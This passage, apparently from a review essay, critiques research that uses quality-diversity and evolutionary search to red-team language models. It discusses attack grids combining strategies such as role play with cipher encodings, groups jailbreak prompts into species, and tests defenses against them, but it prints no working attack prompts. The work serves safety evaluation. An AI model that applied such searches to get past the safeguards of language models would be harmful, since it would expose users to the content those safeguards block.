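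Some of the landscape's features may come from the measuring method. The maps contain narrow bands of low scores at authority levels of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, which the researchers interpret as thresholds in how models recognize authority. But a language model asked for a score may tend to give round numbers such as 0.35 and 0.40. With 25 intervals, if each upper limit belongs to the next interval, no multiple of 0.05 falls in 0.36–0.40, 0.56–0.60 or 0.76–0.80. The rows for those intervals lie close to the reported bands and would stay nearly empty whatever the target did.

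The scoring formula might also explain why GPT-5-Mini's score peaked at exactly 0.50. The listed settings give equal weight to the judges' votes and their probabilities. If the experiment used those settings, a reply that neither judge votes unsafe can't score above 0.50. The result still suggests that the search found no clear failures, but it doesn't suggest that the model's replies were half harmful.

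The researchers also claim that no continuous defense, meaning one that changes similar prompts in similar ways, can remove these basins without altering harmless prompts. Their argument uses the bound

$$f(D(x)) \ge 0.5 - LK\,\mathrm{dist}(x,Z),$$

where $f$ is the harm score, $D(x)$ is the prompt after the defense has rewritten it, and $Z$ is the set of safe prompts. $L$ limits how quickly the score can change with distance, and $K$ limits how far the defense can stretch distances. They tested three defenses and found no violations.

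The paper's own estimates make this test very weak. $L$ is 6.75 and the smallest $K$ is 13.14, so $LK$ is about 89, which makes the right side negative for any prompt more than 0.006 from the nearest safe one. That is about a seventh of a cell's width if distance is measured on the grid. Harm scores can't be negative, so almost any defense would pass. The most effective of the three defenses left only 27% of the original failure cells above the threshold. In the other cells, either the score fell or the new search found no prompt.

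The map also doesn't show the kind of harm, because fitness keeps only the highest of the ten scores. A prompt about malware and one about self-harm compete for the same cell if they are equally indirect and claim equal authority. When the researchers tested five more models with 3,000 queries each, they found 28 cells where all five failed, but these cells may contain quite different weaknesses. The two scales don't capture misspellings, slang or any other style that doesn't affect indirectness or authority. All the tests use single messages.

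### Combining strategies and encodings

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* sorts attacks into 216 cells, using six strategies (such as role play), six encodings (from plain text to simple ciphers) and six ranges of prompt length.

Each candidate is a recipe, and a program builds the prompt from it. The strategy and encoding are therefore known exactly, which avoids the mislabeling in Rainbow Teaming. (The paper wrongly describes Rainbow Teaming as searching a learned embedding space. Its grid uses fixed, named categories.)

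The search was small. For most targets, it ran 30 generations of 30 candidates, which is 900 queries, or about four per cell. It filled 36 cells and stopped filling new ones after about 20 generations. Some of the remaining cells may be impossible to fill, because the templates and encodings largely determine a prompt's length.

The grid has no axis for type of harm, since every attack contains the same generic request for help with something harmful. The experiment can't show whether a combination that works for fraud also works for self-harm. A simple program scores the replies by looking for typical refusal phrases, and a manual check of 50 replies put its error rate at about 12%. The paper is also inconsistent about the possible scores, since its scoring rule allows only 0, 0.4 and 1 but several of its main results are 0.8.

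The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show the limits of a grid based only on prompts. All six strategies reached 0.4, the score for an ambiguous reply. The archive contained different strategies and encodings, but the scores showed no difference in how the model responded, so the search had nothing to improve on. A judge that distinguished between kinds of ambiguous reply might have guided the search.

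The "multi-turn" strategy uses a single message written to resemble part of a longer exchange, so it can't find failures that develop over a real conversation. The search also can't go beyond the six listed strategies, because mutation only recombines the listed parts. Testing real conversations and agents is left to future work.

### Grouping prompts without a grid

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* dispenses with named categories. It compares the texts of the prompts and groups similar ones into species, which then supply the parents for new prompts. The researchers tested two measures of similarity. One is the distance between embeddings. The other uses a model that estimates whether one text implies another:

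$$d(p,q) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(p \to q) + P(q \to p)\big],$$

where $P(p \to q)$ is the estimated probability that $p$ implies $q$. "A red car is outside" implies "a car is outside", but the reverse doesn't hold. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is 0.5.

They combined each measure with two ways of grouping prompts into species. One compares every prompt with the leader of a species, its fittest member. The other, based on density, joins prompts through chains of close neighbors. For example, a question about returning a coat may be close to one about returning a gift card, which is close to one about spending a gift card. All three then belong to one species, even though the first and last have little in common.

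In an archive of 3,139 prompts, density-based grouping produced species in which 1.7% of the prompts were off topic when the researchers used embeddings, compared with 80.6% when they used implication. With leaders, the figures were 0.14% and 6.6%. So even without a grid, the designer still influences what counts as different by choosing the similarity measure, the grouping rule and the distance threshold.

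The researchers then ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 prompts per run, against Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran a search without species. The table shows medians, with fitness averaged over the 50 best prompts of each run.

| Similarity measure and grouping | Fitness of the best 50 | Number of species |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leaders | 0.69 | 89 |
| Embeddings, density | 0.80 | 55 |
| Implication, leaders | 0.63 | 60.5 |
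| Implication, density | 0.80 | 2 |
| No species | 0.60 | – |

The version with only two species tied for the highest fitness, and the one with the most species did not have the most varied top prompts. Variety among the best 50 prompts declined during the search in every version. The differences in fitness between the grouping methods are uncertain. With embeddings, density-based grouping had higher fitness by 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.22. With implication, the difference was 0.16 in the same direction, but the interval also included zero.

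The versions differed more clearly in the kinds of attack that survived. Above a fitness of 0.9, the version with embeddings and density had 21 species covering 20 topics, while the version with implication and density had 70 ungrouped prompts covering only seven topics. Of those 70 prompts, 34 descended from a single starting prompt about attacking databases. A tester who counted all 70 as separate weaknesses would have greatly overestimated the variety.

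Even the better version can't distinguish failures by how the target behaves, because both measures are computed only from the prompts. The researchers acknowledge that a difference in text "does not establish that two prompts produce different model behavior". Fitness is also a single score, a moderation model's rating for illicit content. The starting prompts cover many subjects, but the search favors those that can be steered toward that kind of harm.

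### Asking a language model for categories

A language model could propose the categories instead of choosing among those a person wrote. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) tries this for robots that learn to handle objects. The model suggests behavior descriptors for MAP-Elites by first picking a moment in the attempt and then picking what to measure at that moment. It can't pick the same option twice, so it has to suggest options beyond its first choices. The method then combines the suggestions into candidate descriptors.

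The researchers restrict the choices because they found it easy to get a descriptor that seems relevant, but much harder to get one that helps the search and produces useful variety. For chatbots, a model might well suggest sorting failures by topic or politeness, which seem relevant but may be unrelated to why the target fails.

Success is easier to define in robotics than in red teaming, where people dispute what counts as a failure. A model that proposes the categories, writes the attacks and judges the replies could overlook the same harm at all three stages. Using different models would help only if they overlooked different harms. People from affected groups could add harms that none of the models suggested.

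Language models could also propose categories after the search. If the tester has saved every prompt, reply and action, a model can read them, suggest differences the original grid ignored, and re-sort the failures. This requires no further queries to the target, so it takes much less compute than rerunning the search with another axis. It can separate two faults that shared a cell, but it can't find failures in situations the search never tried.
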